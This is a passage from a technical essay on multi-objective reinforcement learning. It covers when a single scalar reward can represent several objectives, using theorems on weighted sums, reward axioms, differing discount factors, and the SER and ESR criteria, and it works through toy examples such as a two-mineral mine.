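| Constraint, then maximise | by J₁ until it reaches a target, then by J₂ | all policies reach the target, none do, or both rewards rank policies alike |

In these special cases, the rule does not combine the objectives. For example, if safety always has the lowest expected return, the worst-case rule maximises safety alone.

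The mine shows how the other cases fail. Under the worst-case rule, the best p is ½. If the owner wants at least 3 kilos of each mineral, every p from 0.3 to 0.7 meets both targets and every other p meets only one. If the owner wants as much of the second mineral as possible after getting 3 kilos of the first, the best p is 0.3. A value linear in p can't produce any of these three rankings. It can produce the lexicographic ranking, but only because more of the first mineral always means less of the second, so there are no ties to break. If the company could also take a day off, the lexicographic ranking would be impossible too. A large weight on the first mineral would give the same ranking for some pairs of policies but not for all.

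The theorem applies only to rules that use the average returns J₁, …, Jₖ. A rule that applies a nonlinear function to each episode's return before averaging needs more information than these averages, so the theorem does not cover it.

### Ranking every policy and making one policy best

A single reward can make any policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. The reward gives 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. A single reward can therefore produce behaviour that no weighted sum of the objectives favours. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which concerns the ranking of all policies.

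Suppose the company could also dig at a site that yields 0.4 kilos of each mineral a day. No weighted sum of kilos makes this the best site. But a reward of 0 for digging there and −1 for digging anywhere else makes it the best, because the reward can depend on the action rather than on the kilos.

Skalse and Abate nevertheless prefer to consider the whole ranking of policies. In a complex environment, training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. The reward of 0 and −1 ranks these poorly because it treats an idle company and one that digs at the wrong site as equally bad. It also requires the designer to know the right policy in advance. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that defining goals by behaviour leaves the agent little to work out.

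But exact agreement on every policy is a demanding standard. A reward that misranks two terrible policies may do no harm if training never produces either. Skalse and Abate leave open the more useful question of how much a designer can lose by approximating a curved rule with a single reward.

A Markov reward can't express some goals, even if it only has to make the right policies optimal. It can't make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if a random mixture is optimal then so is each action in it. It also can't express "always go in the same direction", because if going left everywhere and going right everywhere are both optimal, then so is going left in some places and right in others. Abel and Ho (2026) describe the general problem in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. A designer divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones,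 and for some divisions no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one.

### The axioms behind a single reward

Bowling and colleagues ask when a Markov reward can represent a designer's preferences. They start with a ranking of lotteries over histories. If this ranking satisfies the four expected-utility axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), then each history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the amount by which it raises that utility. For example, if the utility of digging x kilos is √x, the first kilo earns 1 and the second earns 0.41. This reward is not Markov because it depends on how much the agent has already dug.

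To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step and let A and B be two histories that could follow it. The axiom requires indifference between these two lotteries:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B alone otherwise;
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A alone otherwise.

In terms of utilities, this means that

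u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(u(A) − u(B)).

So putting t first shrinks the difference in utility between A and B by a factor γ, which can depend on t but not on A or B. If B is the empty history, with a utility of zero, the equation becomes u(t, A) = u(t) + γu(A), which is the usual formula for a discounted return, with u(t) as the reward for the step. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms are necessary and sufficient for this form, and have published a version of the proof that a computer can check.

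None of these axioms involves reward components. A reward of √x + √y at each step satisfies all five, although it isn't a weighted sum of the components x and y. A single Markov reward must therefore be added up over time, but it needn't be a weighted sum of components. A weighted sum is required only if the ranking must also depend solely on each component's expected return, as in Skalse and Abate's theorem.

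Which axiom fails depends on where the square roots are applied. If they apply to the return of each episode, the ranking satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth. A kilo of the first mineral and a kilo of the second are equally good alone, so they should remain equally good after the company has dug a kilo of the first. But adding another kilo of the first gives a total of √2 ≈ 1.41, while adding a kilo of the second gives 1 + 1 = 2. If the square roots apply to the average return, the ranking breaks independence, because it prefers a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) to either one for certain.

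### Which axioms a designer might reject

Completeness requires a judgement about every pair of options, even if the judgement is that they are equally good. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that some philosophers consider incomparable. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must exclude such goals. A designer who thinks no amount of comfort is comparable with a loss of privacy may not accept this exclusion, but an agent with one policy must still act in some way when the two conflict.

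Independence and continuity both fail when the designer sets a limit on an average. Suppose a taxi company wants to save time but allows an average of at most one near miss per hundred trips. It can choose among three routes:

| Route | Minutes saved per trip | Near misses per hundred trips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But if it uses C for half its trips, using B for the other half saves an average of 2.5 minutes with one near miss, while using A saves only half a minute. The company then prefers B to A, which violates independence. Its preferences also violate continuity. Since it prefers A to C and C to B, continuity requires some mixture of A and B to be exactly as good as C. But A alone is better than C, and any mixture of A with B breaks the limit, which makes it worse than C. Bowling and colleagues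 use a similar example to explain why constrained problems don't fit the reward hypothesis. The company's preferences are not obviously irrational, particularly if a regulator enforces the limit.

A designer can also reject only the continuity axiom. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any extra chance of it outweighs everything else. Preferences that satisfy the remaining axioms then require two numbers, the probability of staying safe and an expected reward that matters only when those probabilities are equal. With discounting, this lexicographic objective, like a single reward, always has a policy that is best from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomness. Under a constraint on an average, the best policy may need randomness and may depend on the starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute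 this difference to constraints violating the independence axiom, which lexicographic objectives satisfy.

The drawback is that the agent would rather earn 1 with a 99% chance of staying safe than a million with a 98.9% chance. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such objectives suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable. In practice, an agent that estimates its risks from data will also almost never find two policies with exactly equal risks, so the reward may never influence its choice.

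Of the axioms, a multi-objective designer has most reason to reject the fifth, since it makes the past irrelevant to what is worth doing next. Bowling and colleagues give an example with a penalty for variation in the return. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, its choice must depend on what it received, with 0 after a 1 and 1 after a 0, so that the total is always 1.

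The usual remedy is to put the relevant part of the past into the state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running total, called a stock. Abel and Ho note that this allows goals such as keeping a return within a given range. For the mine, the stock would be the kilos dug so far, which would make the reward of 1 for the first kilo and 0.41 for the second Markov.

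Another remedy is to stop adding rewards over time. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) replaces the discounted sum with other summaries, such as the highest or lowest reward in an episode. An algorithm can still calculate these one step at a time, because the lowest reward in an episode is the lower of the first reward and the lowest of the rest. The highest reward suits a search for new drugs, where one excellent compound matters more than many mediocre ones. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) suggests multiplying welfare across periods when their scales can't be compared. This agrees with the earlier result that arbitrary units lead to products.

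Pitis's more basic objection to this approach is that people often judge a history partly by what could have happened instead. A narrow escape and an uneventful drive may contain the same rewards, but a designer may think worse of the policy that led to the narrow escape. It is therefore unclear why a ranking of histories should satisfy independence. Pitis instead applies the axioms to a state paired with the policy followed from it, so that all the possible futures are included.

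### When objectives have different discount factors

So far, every component has had the same discount factor. Pitis shows that if the factors differ, even a weighted sum of returns can't be expressed by a Markov reward.

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play every day. Play is worth 0.5 on the day the agent chooses it and has a discount factor of 0.5. Work is worth 0.3 on the day the agent chooses it and has a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of the two discounted returns.

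| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice, and if it recalculates, it will play again. If it recalculates every day, it will never work, which is the worst plan in the table.

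Choosing at random doesn't help, because an agent that plays with probability p every day gets 3 − 2p, which is at most 3.00. To get 3.20, the agent has to remember that it has already played. Since a Markov reward always has an optimal policy that needs no memory, no such reward can represent these preferences.

The general theorem combines Harsanyi's premises with dynamic consistency, which means that today's ranking of plans for tomorrow matches tomorrow's ranking. Every objective must also affect the aggregate.

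By Harsanyi's theorem, the aggregate is a weighted sum with fixed weights. Suppose two plans for tomorrow are equally good for work, but one is better for play by d. If play has weight w, the plans' aggregate values tomorrow differ by wd. Seen from today, the plans differ by 0.5d for play and therefore by 0.5wd in aggregate, so the aggregate's discount factor must be 0.5. The same argument with two plans that differ only in work gives a discount factor of 0.9, which is a contradiction.

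The contradiction disappears if all the objectives have the same discount factor. This is normal in a single training run, where the designer chooses one γ for accuracy, length and format. The theorem matters more when the objectives belong to people who differ in patience. Pitis raises the possibility of imposing one correct discount factor on everybody, but does not argue that one exists.

Pitis solves this by letting the weights change over time. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor and divides by the aggregate's. It needs to remember only one extra number per objective. If the aggregate's discount factor is 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1, while the weight on play falls to 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 after one day. On the first day, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays. On the second day, play is worth only 0.28, so the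 agent works from then on.

The theorem does not determine the aggregate's discount factor. Pitis mentions several options, including the highest individual factor, and warns against choosing one just because it seems to work. The choice doesn't affect which plan is best from the start, because the changing weights compensate for it, but it does affect comparisons between situations with different pasts.

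### Serving patient and impatient people

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem arises even when everyone receives the same rewards. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expand it, each loses $1 million in the year of the expansion and earns $6 million a year after that. Alice's discount factor is ⅔ and Bob's is ⅓, so Alice would expand immediately and Bob never would.

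| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| After one year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| After two years | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| After three years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Waiting two years to expand gives the highest total. A manager who can't keep track of the year does worse. Expanding with a probability of a quarter each year gives a total of 13.7 for that manager, which is better than expanding immediately or never.

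Because Alice and Bob receive the same amounts, their total is also the return of a single reward with an unusual discount. A dollar for each of them counts as 2 in the first year, 1 in the second, 0.56 in the third and 0.33 in the fourth. The ratio of each figure to the one before rises over time, so the pair become more patient the further ahead they look. Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience, has the same property. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that with any discount of this kind, an agent can be sure of maximising one fixed objective only if its state includes the time. Otherwise the agent in effect restarts the discount at every step, as the procrastinator does.

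Bahmani and colleagues prove that a step counter is all the extra memory an agent needs to maximise the total. They also give an algorithm that finds the best policy efficiently, provided the discount factors are not too close together. In one example, with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, the algorithm has to look 762 steps ahead. Finding the best memoryless policy, which ignores the counter, is no easier. It is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for it in general.

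However, after a certain number of steps, the best policy is to do whatever the most patient person wants and use everyone else's preferences only to break ties. Pitis's changing weights have the same effect. In the example of work and play, the weight on play is below 0.003 after ten days. A household robot that followed this rule would soon ignore the less patient member of the couple, even though that person's wish to enjoy today is just as strong on the tenth day as on the first.

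For Pitis, one reason not to insist on dynamic consistency over long periods is that it lets the first day's preferences govern every later day. One alternative is to reset the weights every N steps. Another, which Pitis calls historical discounting, mixes a fraction of the current preferences back into the weights at every step.

Pitis tests historical discounting in a version of the example where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play instead of daily play. If the agent always follows its first-day preferences, it plays once and then always works, which is worth 3.20 under those preferences. If it mixes in 10% of its current preferences at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.105 under the first-day preferences, about 3% less. If it gives no weight to past preferences, it plays for the first five days, and the value under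 the first-day preferences falls to 2.635.

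## What weighted sums miss in multi-objective reinforcement learning

An agent trained on a weighted sum may ignore one of its objectives entirely. For some goals, like the mine owner's, adjusting the weights cannot make the agent's behaviour balanced.

### Corners and dips

Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its average kilos of the first mineral on the horizontal axis and of the second on the vertical axis. For any given weights, points with equal weighted totals lie on a straight line, and higher totals lie on parallel lines further out. The highest total belongs to the last attainable point the line touches as it slides outwards. With A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (4, 4), that point is A if the first mineral has the larger weight and B if the second does; if the weights are equal, the line reaches A and B together. C lies below the straight line between A and B, so the sliding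 line always passes C before it reaches the last point.

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the convex hull is the set of policies that are best for some choice of weights. Here it contains only A and B, while the Pareto front also contains C.

The dip disappears if the company can choose its site at random. A fair coin toss between A and B averages (5, 5), which beats C on both minerals. Roijers and colleagues show that for every policy, some mixture of policies from the convex hull has average returns at least as high on every objective. They conclude that the full Pareto front matters only when the aggregate may be curved and the policy must not be random. A doctor, for example, might think it unethical to choose a patient's treatment by coin toss.

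Switching between sites during an episode can also fill the dip. In another of their examples, an agent earns (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1) at each step. With γ = 0.9, earning (1, 1) at every step gives a return of (10, 10), while alternating between the other two gives about (15.8, 14.2). If the mining company could move its equipment halfway through an episode, it would get (5, 5) in every episode, so C is worth considering only if the equipment has to stay at one site throughout.

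Even when mixing fills the dip, a weighted sum still can't single out the even mix. Suppose the owner applies √x + √y to the average returns, so that (5, 5) is best. With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of them have the same total, so training could produce any of them. With any other weights, training produces A or B alone. If a designer gradually changes the weights, the agent jumps from one mineral to the other. Flat edges like the one from A to B are normal. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) explains that when there are finitely many states and actions, the attainable averages form a shape with flat sides, and each corner comes from a policy with no randomness.

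### Balance on average or in every episode

If the two returns are combined as √x + √y, the coin toss beats C under scalarised expected returns (SER), but C wins under expected scalarised returns (ESR) because each episode of the toss yields only one mineral. With a weighted sum, each option gets the same score under both criteria.

SER is the right criterion if the company stores its minerals and sells them over many years, while ESR is right if each episode fulfils a separate contract with two clients who both need a delivery.

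You can't infer much about individual episodes from a good SER score. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, point out that a policy can be optimal under SER and still score zero under ESR if it does well on one objective or the other but never on both in the same episode. A policy behaved this way in an experiment in *AETDICE*, where a simulated taxi served two groups of passengers. The policy trained for ESR served both groups in each of 100 episodes, while the one trained for SER served only one group per episode and balanced the two only on average.

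### Why the past matters

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the next reward and the discounted value of what follows. This lets the agent choose its next action without considering the rewards it has already earned, but it no longer works when the objectives are combined nonlinearly.

Peng and colleagues give an example where the aggregate is the product of two returns. The agent can earn a further (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it counts only these future returns, it should take (1, 1), because the products are 1 and 0. But if it has already earned (0, 10), the total returns would be (1, 11) or (10, 10), with products 11 and 100, so it should take (10, 0).

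Adding the running total of each component to the state, like the stock of kilos dug so far, makes the recursion work again. Let V(s, R, t) be the best expected score from state s with running totals R and t steps left. Leaving out discounting,

V(s, R, 0) = U(R)

V(s, R, t) = max over actions of the average of V(s′, R + r, t − 1),

where r is the list of rewards for the step and s′ is the next state. The aggregate U appears only at the end of the episode, when the totals are final.

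The drawback is that the algorithm needs a value for each combination of totals in every state. If an episode has 100 steps, each reward is at most 1 and the algorithm rounds totals to whole numbers, there are roughly 10,000 combinations for two objectives and ten billion for five.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, identify another drawback. An ordinary agent no longer needs rewards once training ends, but an agent that keeps running totals must go on measuring them. In their example, the agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random and then chooses between the same two rewards. Its score is the smaller of its two totals. An agent that has measured its first reward can always choose the other one and finish with (4, 4), for a score of 4, while an agent that hasn't will choose wrongly half the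 time and average 2.

This matters especially for robots, because engineers often measure rewards in the laboratory with motion-capture systems or thermal cameras that the finished robot won't have. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to estimate the missing rewards, but the agent must also learn its policy using those estimates. Suppose the agent in the example could also take a route that always ends with (3, 3). If it learned with true rewards and then had to rely on estimates, it would still take the random route, because that route scored 4 during training. But the reward model would output the average, (2, 2), for the first step, so the agent would score 2. An agent trained on the estimates from the start would take the safe route and score 3.

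Rodriguez-Soto proves that if an optimal policy exists under SER from a given state, then some optimal policy needs no memory, although it may have to choose actions at random. Under ESR, by contrast, the agent may need memory, but it never needs to choose at random once its state includes the totals so far and the time. An agent under SER also can't judge an action by its consequences alone, because the value of another kilo depends on how much of each mineral the policy produces on average.

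### When no policy is best in every state

With a single reward and finitely many states and actions, some policy is best from every state at once. Rodriguez-Soto uses a two-step environment to show that nonlinear aggregates can lose this property. The agent first collects rewards of (1, 0), then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1), without discounting. The aggregate is the Chebyshev function, which multiplies each component's distance from a target by a weight and takes the negative of the largest result. The target is (3.5, 20) and the weights are 1 and 1/19.

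| Evaluated from | Choosing (2, 20) | Choosing (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| the start | −0.5 | −1 |
| the second step | −1.5 | −1 |

From the start, the agent should plan to take (2, 20), but at the second step (3, 1) looks better. Choosing at random doesn't resolve the conflict under SER, because the best probability of taking (2, 20) is 75% when evaluated from the start and 25% from the second step.

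Smooth functions can fail in the same way as the Chebyshev function, which has kinks. In the same environment, Rodriguez-Soto uses √(x² + 1) + y/20. This function is smooth, increases strictly for positive x, and has one term per component. From the start, (3, 1) scores higher than (2, 20), at 4.17 to 4.16, but at the second step (2, 20) scores higher, at 3.24 to 3.21. Every mixture of the two scores lower than the better option, so no policy is optimal in both states.

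Rodriguez-Soto calls a policy contradictory if it is optimal from the start but not in the states it later reaches, and warns that standard algorithms don't detect this because they evaluate policies only from the start. The evaluation at the second step ignores the reward of (1, 0) that the agent has already received. If the designer cares about the whole episode, the agent should count that reward and keep to its original plan. But the contradiction is a real problem if the agent can't keep a running total of its rewards, or if the designer wants each state judged without counting earlier rewards.

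A best policy may not exist even from a single state. Suppose the agent chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the aggregate is x/2 + y plus a bonus of 1 if x is above zero. Under SER, an agent that takes (1, 0) with probability p > 0 scores 2 − p/2, so it can always score higher by lowering p. But at p = 0 it loses the bonus and scores only 1. A designer could easily write such an aggregate by rewarding "at least some" of an objective.

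Rodriguez-Soto also proves conditions that prevent these problems when there are finitely many states and actions. Under SER, if the aggregate is continuous, an optimal policy exists from any one state. A single policy is optimal from every state if the aggregate is an increasing function of a weighted sum, such as (x + y)³. Under ESR, the guarantee for every state covers only a weighted sum plus a constant, because applying a nonlinear function to even a single reward changes the agent's attitude to risk. In one example, the agent chooses between a sure 19 and an even chance of 30 or 10, and the utility rises very steeply between 10 and 20. If the agent already has 10, the gamble can't take its total below 20 and has the higher expected utility, 300 versus 290. If the agent has nothing, the sure 19 has the higher expected utility, 181 versus 155. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary,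 so other aggregates may also be safe in a particular environment.

Vamplew and Foale's example contradicts one of the ESR results. Rodriguez-Soto states that, under an assumption about which returns are possible, a continuous aggregate always has an optimal policy that needs no memory. In the example, the aggregate is the minimum, which is continuous, and the assumption holds, but policies without memory average at most 2 while a policy with memory scores 4. Rodriguez-Soto's proof compares policies without memory only with one another. An optimal policy does exist under ESR for episodes of fixed length with finitely many states, actions and rewards, because the recursion with running totals finds one.

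### What recent algorithms guarantee

Peng and colleagues turn that recursion into an algorithm with a guarantee. It rounds the running totals down to a grid, and if the grid is fine enough, the resulting policy's ESR score is within any chosen error ε of the best possible. They assume that:

- small changes in the totals cause only small changes in the aggregate;
- rewards are bounded and, for a given state and action, not random;
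- there are only a few objectives.

The ban on random rewards is necessary because an algorithm given only a reward's average can't calculate the average of a curved function of that reward. For the aggregate ln(1 + x₁) + … + ln(1 + x_d), where d is the number of objectives, the running time grows roughly as (1/ε)^d, where ε is the error, apart from the effect of longer episodes. Halving the error therefore takes about 4 times as long with two objectives and 32 times as long with five.

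This algorithm needs a model of the environment. A second version learns the model by exploring, but its guarantee holds only if it is given the best achievable score, which a designer would rarely know.

In simulations, a taxi had 100 steps to serve two to five groups of passengers, and its score was the geometric mean of the groups' rewards. With two groups, the algorithm scored 7.6, the best alternative scored 6.4, and a weighted sum with equal weights scored 0 because it always left at least one group with nothing. With five groups, the scores were 2.3, 1.2 and 0. But when the score was the smallest group reward, with two groups, the algorithm scored 3.0 and a simple policy that served each group in turn scored 4.1. These experiments used a coarser grid than the guarantee requires.

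For SER, the difficulty is estimating the average returns. A curved aggregate is close to a weighted sum for small changes in these averages, so training can use a weighted sum whose weights change as the policy improves. Each objective's weight is the slope of the aggregate with respect to that objective's average return, calculated at the current averages.

But the agent can only estimate its average returns from samples, and the errors don't cancel out. Suppose the true average of a component is 5, but small samples give 1 or 9 equally often. The slopes of √x at 1 and 9 average 0.33, while the slope at 5 is 0.22. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that this bias is why earlier methods of this type needed a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴. Their method needs about 1/ε², which is the best possible rate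 and the same as for a single reward. Ten times the accuracy takes about 100 times as many samples instead of 10,000.

The method usually estimates the weights from a small batch of episodes and occasionally from a very large one. It combines the results so that the bias is as low as if every batch were large. If the aggregate is smooth enough, a standard method achieves the same rate without this technique.

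Ganesh and Aggarwal assume that the aggregate is concave, meaning that it never has increasing returns, and that its slope doesn't change too abruptly. The slope condition excludes √x near zero, where the slope is infinite, so every average return has to stay above some positive minimum. They also make standard assumptions about the policy, and their error bound includes a term for whatever the agent's policy class can't represent.

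*AETDICE* covers the case where the agent can't experiment and must learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. It handles both criteria, as well as objectives that apply one curve to each episode and another to the averages. The curve for each episode can have almost any smooth shape, but the one for the averages must be concave. The recordings must also include enough different running totals. If they contain no episodes where the taxi has already served one group three times, the method can't learn what to do then and avoids such situations.

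### Is a scalar reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence in animals and machines. Their reward is a scalar, or single number, which they said can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single number can't account for some aspects of biological and artificial intelligence, and argued that relying on one creates unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour in a general AI.

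The geometry of the mine supports Vamplew's side only if the scalar has to be a weighted sum. Silver's side can answer that the reward should be computed from a richer state that includes the running totals. Each step's reward can then be the increase in the aggregate, as in *AETDICE*. Over an episode these rewards add up to the aggregate of the final totals, so an ordinary algorithm that maximises their sum also maximises the ESR score. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns rules that depend only on average returns.

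The answer fails for SER. In the example of the mine that never closes, no scalar reward can rank an even mix of the two minerals above both extremes, even with a richer state.

Even under ESR, the answer shows only that a suitable scalar exists. The designer must know the aggregate before training, and the agent needs the larger state. If priorities change, the designer has to write a new reward and usually train again, while an agent that has learned a set of policies for different priorities can switch to another one. Rodriguez-Soto proves a related result, that if preferences are complete and transitive and there is a best policy in every state, then some utility function has the same best policies. But the function in the proof gives every other policy a score of zero, so a learning agent can't use it to tell whether its policy is improving.

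The safety argument doesn't depend on how many numbers the reward contains. A separate safety score doesn't make an agent safer if a large gain on other objectives can still outweigh a disaster in the combined value. A single-number reward can also penalise disasters as steeply as the designer likes. Keeping the components separate does make it easier for people to see what the agent is trading off.

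### The SFELLA experiments

An early attempt to build such steep penalties into a sum came from Benjamin Smith, who was also a co-author of the reply to Silver, with Robert Klassert and Roland Pihlakas. In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (2022), they tested several curved aggregates. The most successful was split-function exp–log loss aversion (SFELLA), which applies the same curve to every objective and adds the results:

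- f(x) = ln(1 + x) if x is zero or more;
- f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x is negative.

Each additional unit of gain adds less to the aggregate, while each additional unit of loss subtracts more. A gain of 3 adds 1.4, but a loss of 3 subtracts 19, and offsetting that loss through one other objective would take a gain of about 190 million. The aggregate is additively separable and strictly increasing, yet behaves much more like a minimum than a weighted sum when any objective is far below zero.

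Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with a method that puts a threshold on a safety objective, using four small grid worlds designed to test for side effects. In two of them, the agent carried bottles and could drop some. In the other two, it pushed a box that could get stuck or went through doors it could leave open. SFELLA learned faster in three of the four worlds and reached the same final performance. It was also less sensitive to changes in the scale of the objectives.

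They also compared SFELLA with an aggregate made only of exponentials, in a resource-gathering task. The two performed similarly until the researchers added a new resource that never ran out. SFELLA then collected more of the new resource while giving up very little of the old one. An exponential levels off for large gains, so it gives the agent almost no reason to collect more, whereas SFELLA's logarithm keeps rising.

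These were small problems, and despite its advantage over thresholds, SFELLA still depends on the choice of units. If a designer records a loss of 3 as a loss of 6, the penalty rises from 19 to 402. The choice of scale therefore determines which trade-offs the agent will make.

Later work supplies some of the theory these experiments lacked. For gains, SFELLA is the sum of ln(1 + x) that Peng and colleagues use as their worked example, so their ESR guarantee applies to it. That sum is also smooth enough for the standard method that Ganesh and Aggarwal analyse under SER. Neither result covers losses directly, since both require nonnegative rewards.

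*AETDICE* tests a similar kind of penalty on a harder task, a simulated two-legged walker. The researchers first trained the walker to cover as much ground as possible for the energy it used, with an emphasis on saving energy. It adopted a crouching gait and fell in 21.3% of episodes. They then took the logarithm of this efficiency score and added a logarithmic term for staying upright, which falls ever more steeply as the walker's safety margin shrinks. With this change, the walker fell in 1.7% of episodes.

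## Bounded components and bounded totals

The proof that additivity forces a weighted sum assumed that any two lists of components can be added. This isn't always possible, because many reward components have a maximum. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, for example, two accuracies of 0.6 can't be added, because no response has an accuracy of 1.2. A designer may also want a maximum on the total, so that no component can grow until it outweighs everything else. A maximum on the components makes little difference to the proof, but a maximum on the total rules out a weighted sum if the components have no limit.

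### Components with a maximum

Suppose each component runs from 0 to 1, and U(x + y) = U(x) + U(y) must hold only when x + y is also in range. The earlier proof still works, because every fraction between 0 and 1 can be built from equal parts of 1 without leaving the range. The aggregate is therefore w₁x + w₂y, which never exceeds w₁ + w₂.

The argument works only if enough sums of scores fall within the allowed range. If a rater's scores always lie between 3 and 5, the sum of any two is at least 6, which is outside the range, so the additivity requirement never applies and every aggregate meets it. The designer could instead measure gains above 3, which run from 0 to 2. If additivity holds for these gains, the aggregate is affine in the original scores.

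The restricted requirement is hardly easier to accept than the full one, because equal steps must still count equally anywhere in the range.

### Shares of a fixed budget

Additivity sometimes follows from the requirement that shares sum to a fixed total. Suppose a committee sets the weights of a reward. Each member divides a total of 1 among accuracy, safety and brevity, and a rule combines their proposals into one division. The final weight on each component depends only on the weights that members proposed for that component, and it is zero if they all proposed zero.

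János Aczél and Carl Wagner proved in 1980 that with three or more options, such a rule must be a weighted average of the proposals, in which each member's weight is the same for every option. Let x be the list of members' proposals for accuracy and y the list for safety, leaving 1 − x − y for brevity. Let f, g and h be the functions that give the final shares.

1. The shares add up to one, so f(x) + g(y) + h(1 − x − y) = 1.
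2. If every member moves their safety share to accuracy, safety gets zero and f(x + y) + h(1 − x − y) = 1.
3. Subtracting gives f(x + y) = f(x) + g(y). Setting x to zero shows that f and g are the same function, so f is additive wherever the sum stays in range.
4. Shares are never negative, so f is monotone and must be a weighted sum. An option that gets everything from everyone must end up with everything, so the weights add up to 1.

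*Fuzzy Classification Aggregation* (2024) restates the theorem with examples such as operators dividing machine hours among tasks. That version requires the same bounded function to work for both two and three options, instead of setting a condition on options with no support. The effect is the same, because adding a third option that nobody supports can't change the total.

With only two options, curved rules are possible. For example, an option whose average proposal is a can receive a²(3 − 2a). Averages of 0.8 and 0.2 then become 0.896 and 0.104, which add up to 1. But with three options, averages of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.896, 0.028 and 0.028, which leaves 4.8% of the budget unallocated. Medians can also give shares that don't add up to 1. If three members propose (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0, 0.6), the median for every option is 0.4, and the total is 1.2. Dividing by 1.2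 fixes the total, but each option's share then depends on the proposals for the others.

*Settling the Score* (2023) proves a version with equal weights. With three or more options, the plain average is the only option-by-option rule that treats all members alike and, when they all give an option the same score, keeps that score.

Probabilities also add up to 1, and the statistician Kevin McConway proved a similar result for them in 1981. Suppose several forecasters give probabilities for rain, snow and dry weather. If merging rain and snow into "wet" must give the same answer whether it is done before or after combining the forecasts, the combined forecast must be a weighted average. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* considers groups that need probabilities only for certain events. For many such sets of events, a rule that works event by event and respects unanimity must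 still be a weighted average. For a wider class, the rule must apply the same function to every event, but the function can be curved.

The option-by-option condition is the most questionable one. If Ann wants to spend a whole budget on a bridge and Bob wants to spend it all on a tunnel, averaging their allocations equally funds half a bridge and half a tunnel. The theorem also doesn't justify adding a single response's accuracy and safety scores, because those scores don't have to sum to a fixed total.

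### A ceiling on the total

Suppose the components can grow without limit but the total must stay below 1. If some list of components has a value of 0.01, the sum of 101 copies of that list has a value of 1.01 by additivity. The only additive aggregate that stays below 1 is therefore zero everywhere.

A bounded total can rank sure options in the same order as a weighted sum but rank gambles differently. For example, if s is a weighted sum of components, 1 − e^(−s) never reaches 1 and puts sure options in the same order as s. A gamble with equal chances of s = 3 and s = 0 has an average s of 1.5, which is higher than a sure s = 1. But the gamble's average bounded total is 0.48, which is lower than the sure option's 0.63.

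The rule a + b − ab combines two values between 0 and 1 into a total that is also between 0 and 1. If a and b are the chances that two independent attempts succeed, the total is the chance that at least one does, so two values of 0.5 combine to 0.75. The rule is equivalent to adding the values after converting each value x to −log(1 − x), because 1 − (a + b − ab) = (1 − a)(1 − b). On that scale, 0.5 becomes about 0.69 and 0.75 becomes about 1.39, which is twice as much.

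Aczél showed in 1948 that this is true of a very large class of rules. Let F(a, b) combine two values from an interval that leaves out at least one of its endpoints. Suppose F is continuous, strictly increasing in both values, and associative, so that combining a and b first and then adding c gives the same result as combining a with the combination of b and c. Then there is a continuous, strictly monotone change of scale φ with

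φ(F(a, b)) = φ(a) + φ(b).

The scale is unique apart from a constant multiplier. The order of a and b can't matter either, although the theorem doesn't assume this.

| Rule | Range | Scale on which it is addition |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | all numbers | a |
| ab | above 0 | log a |
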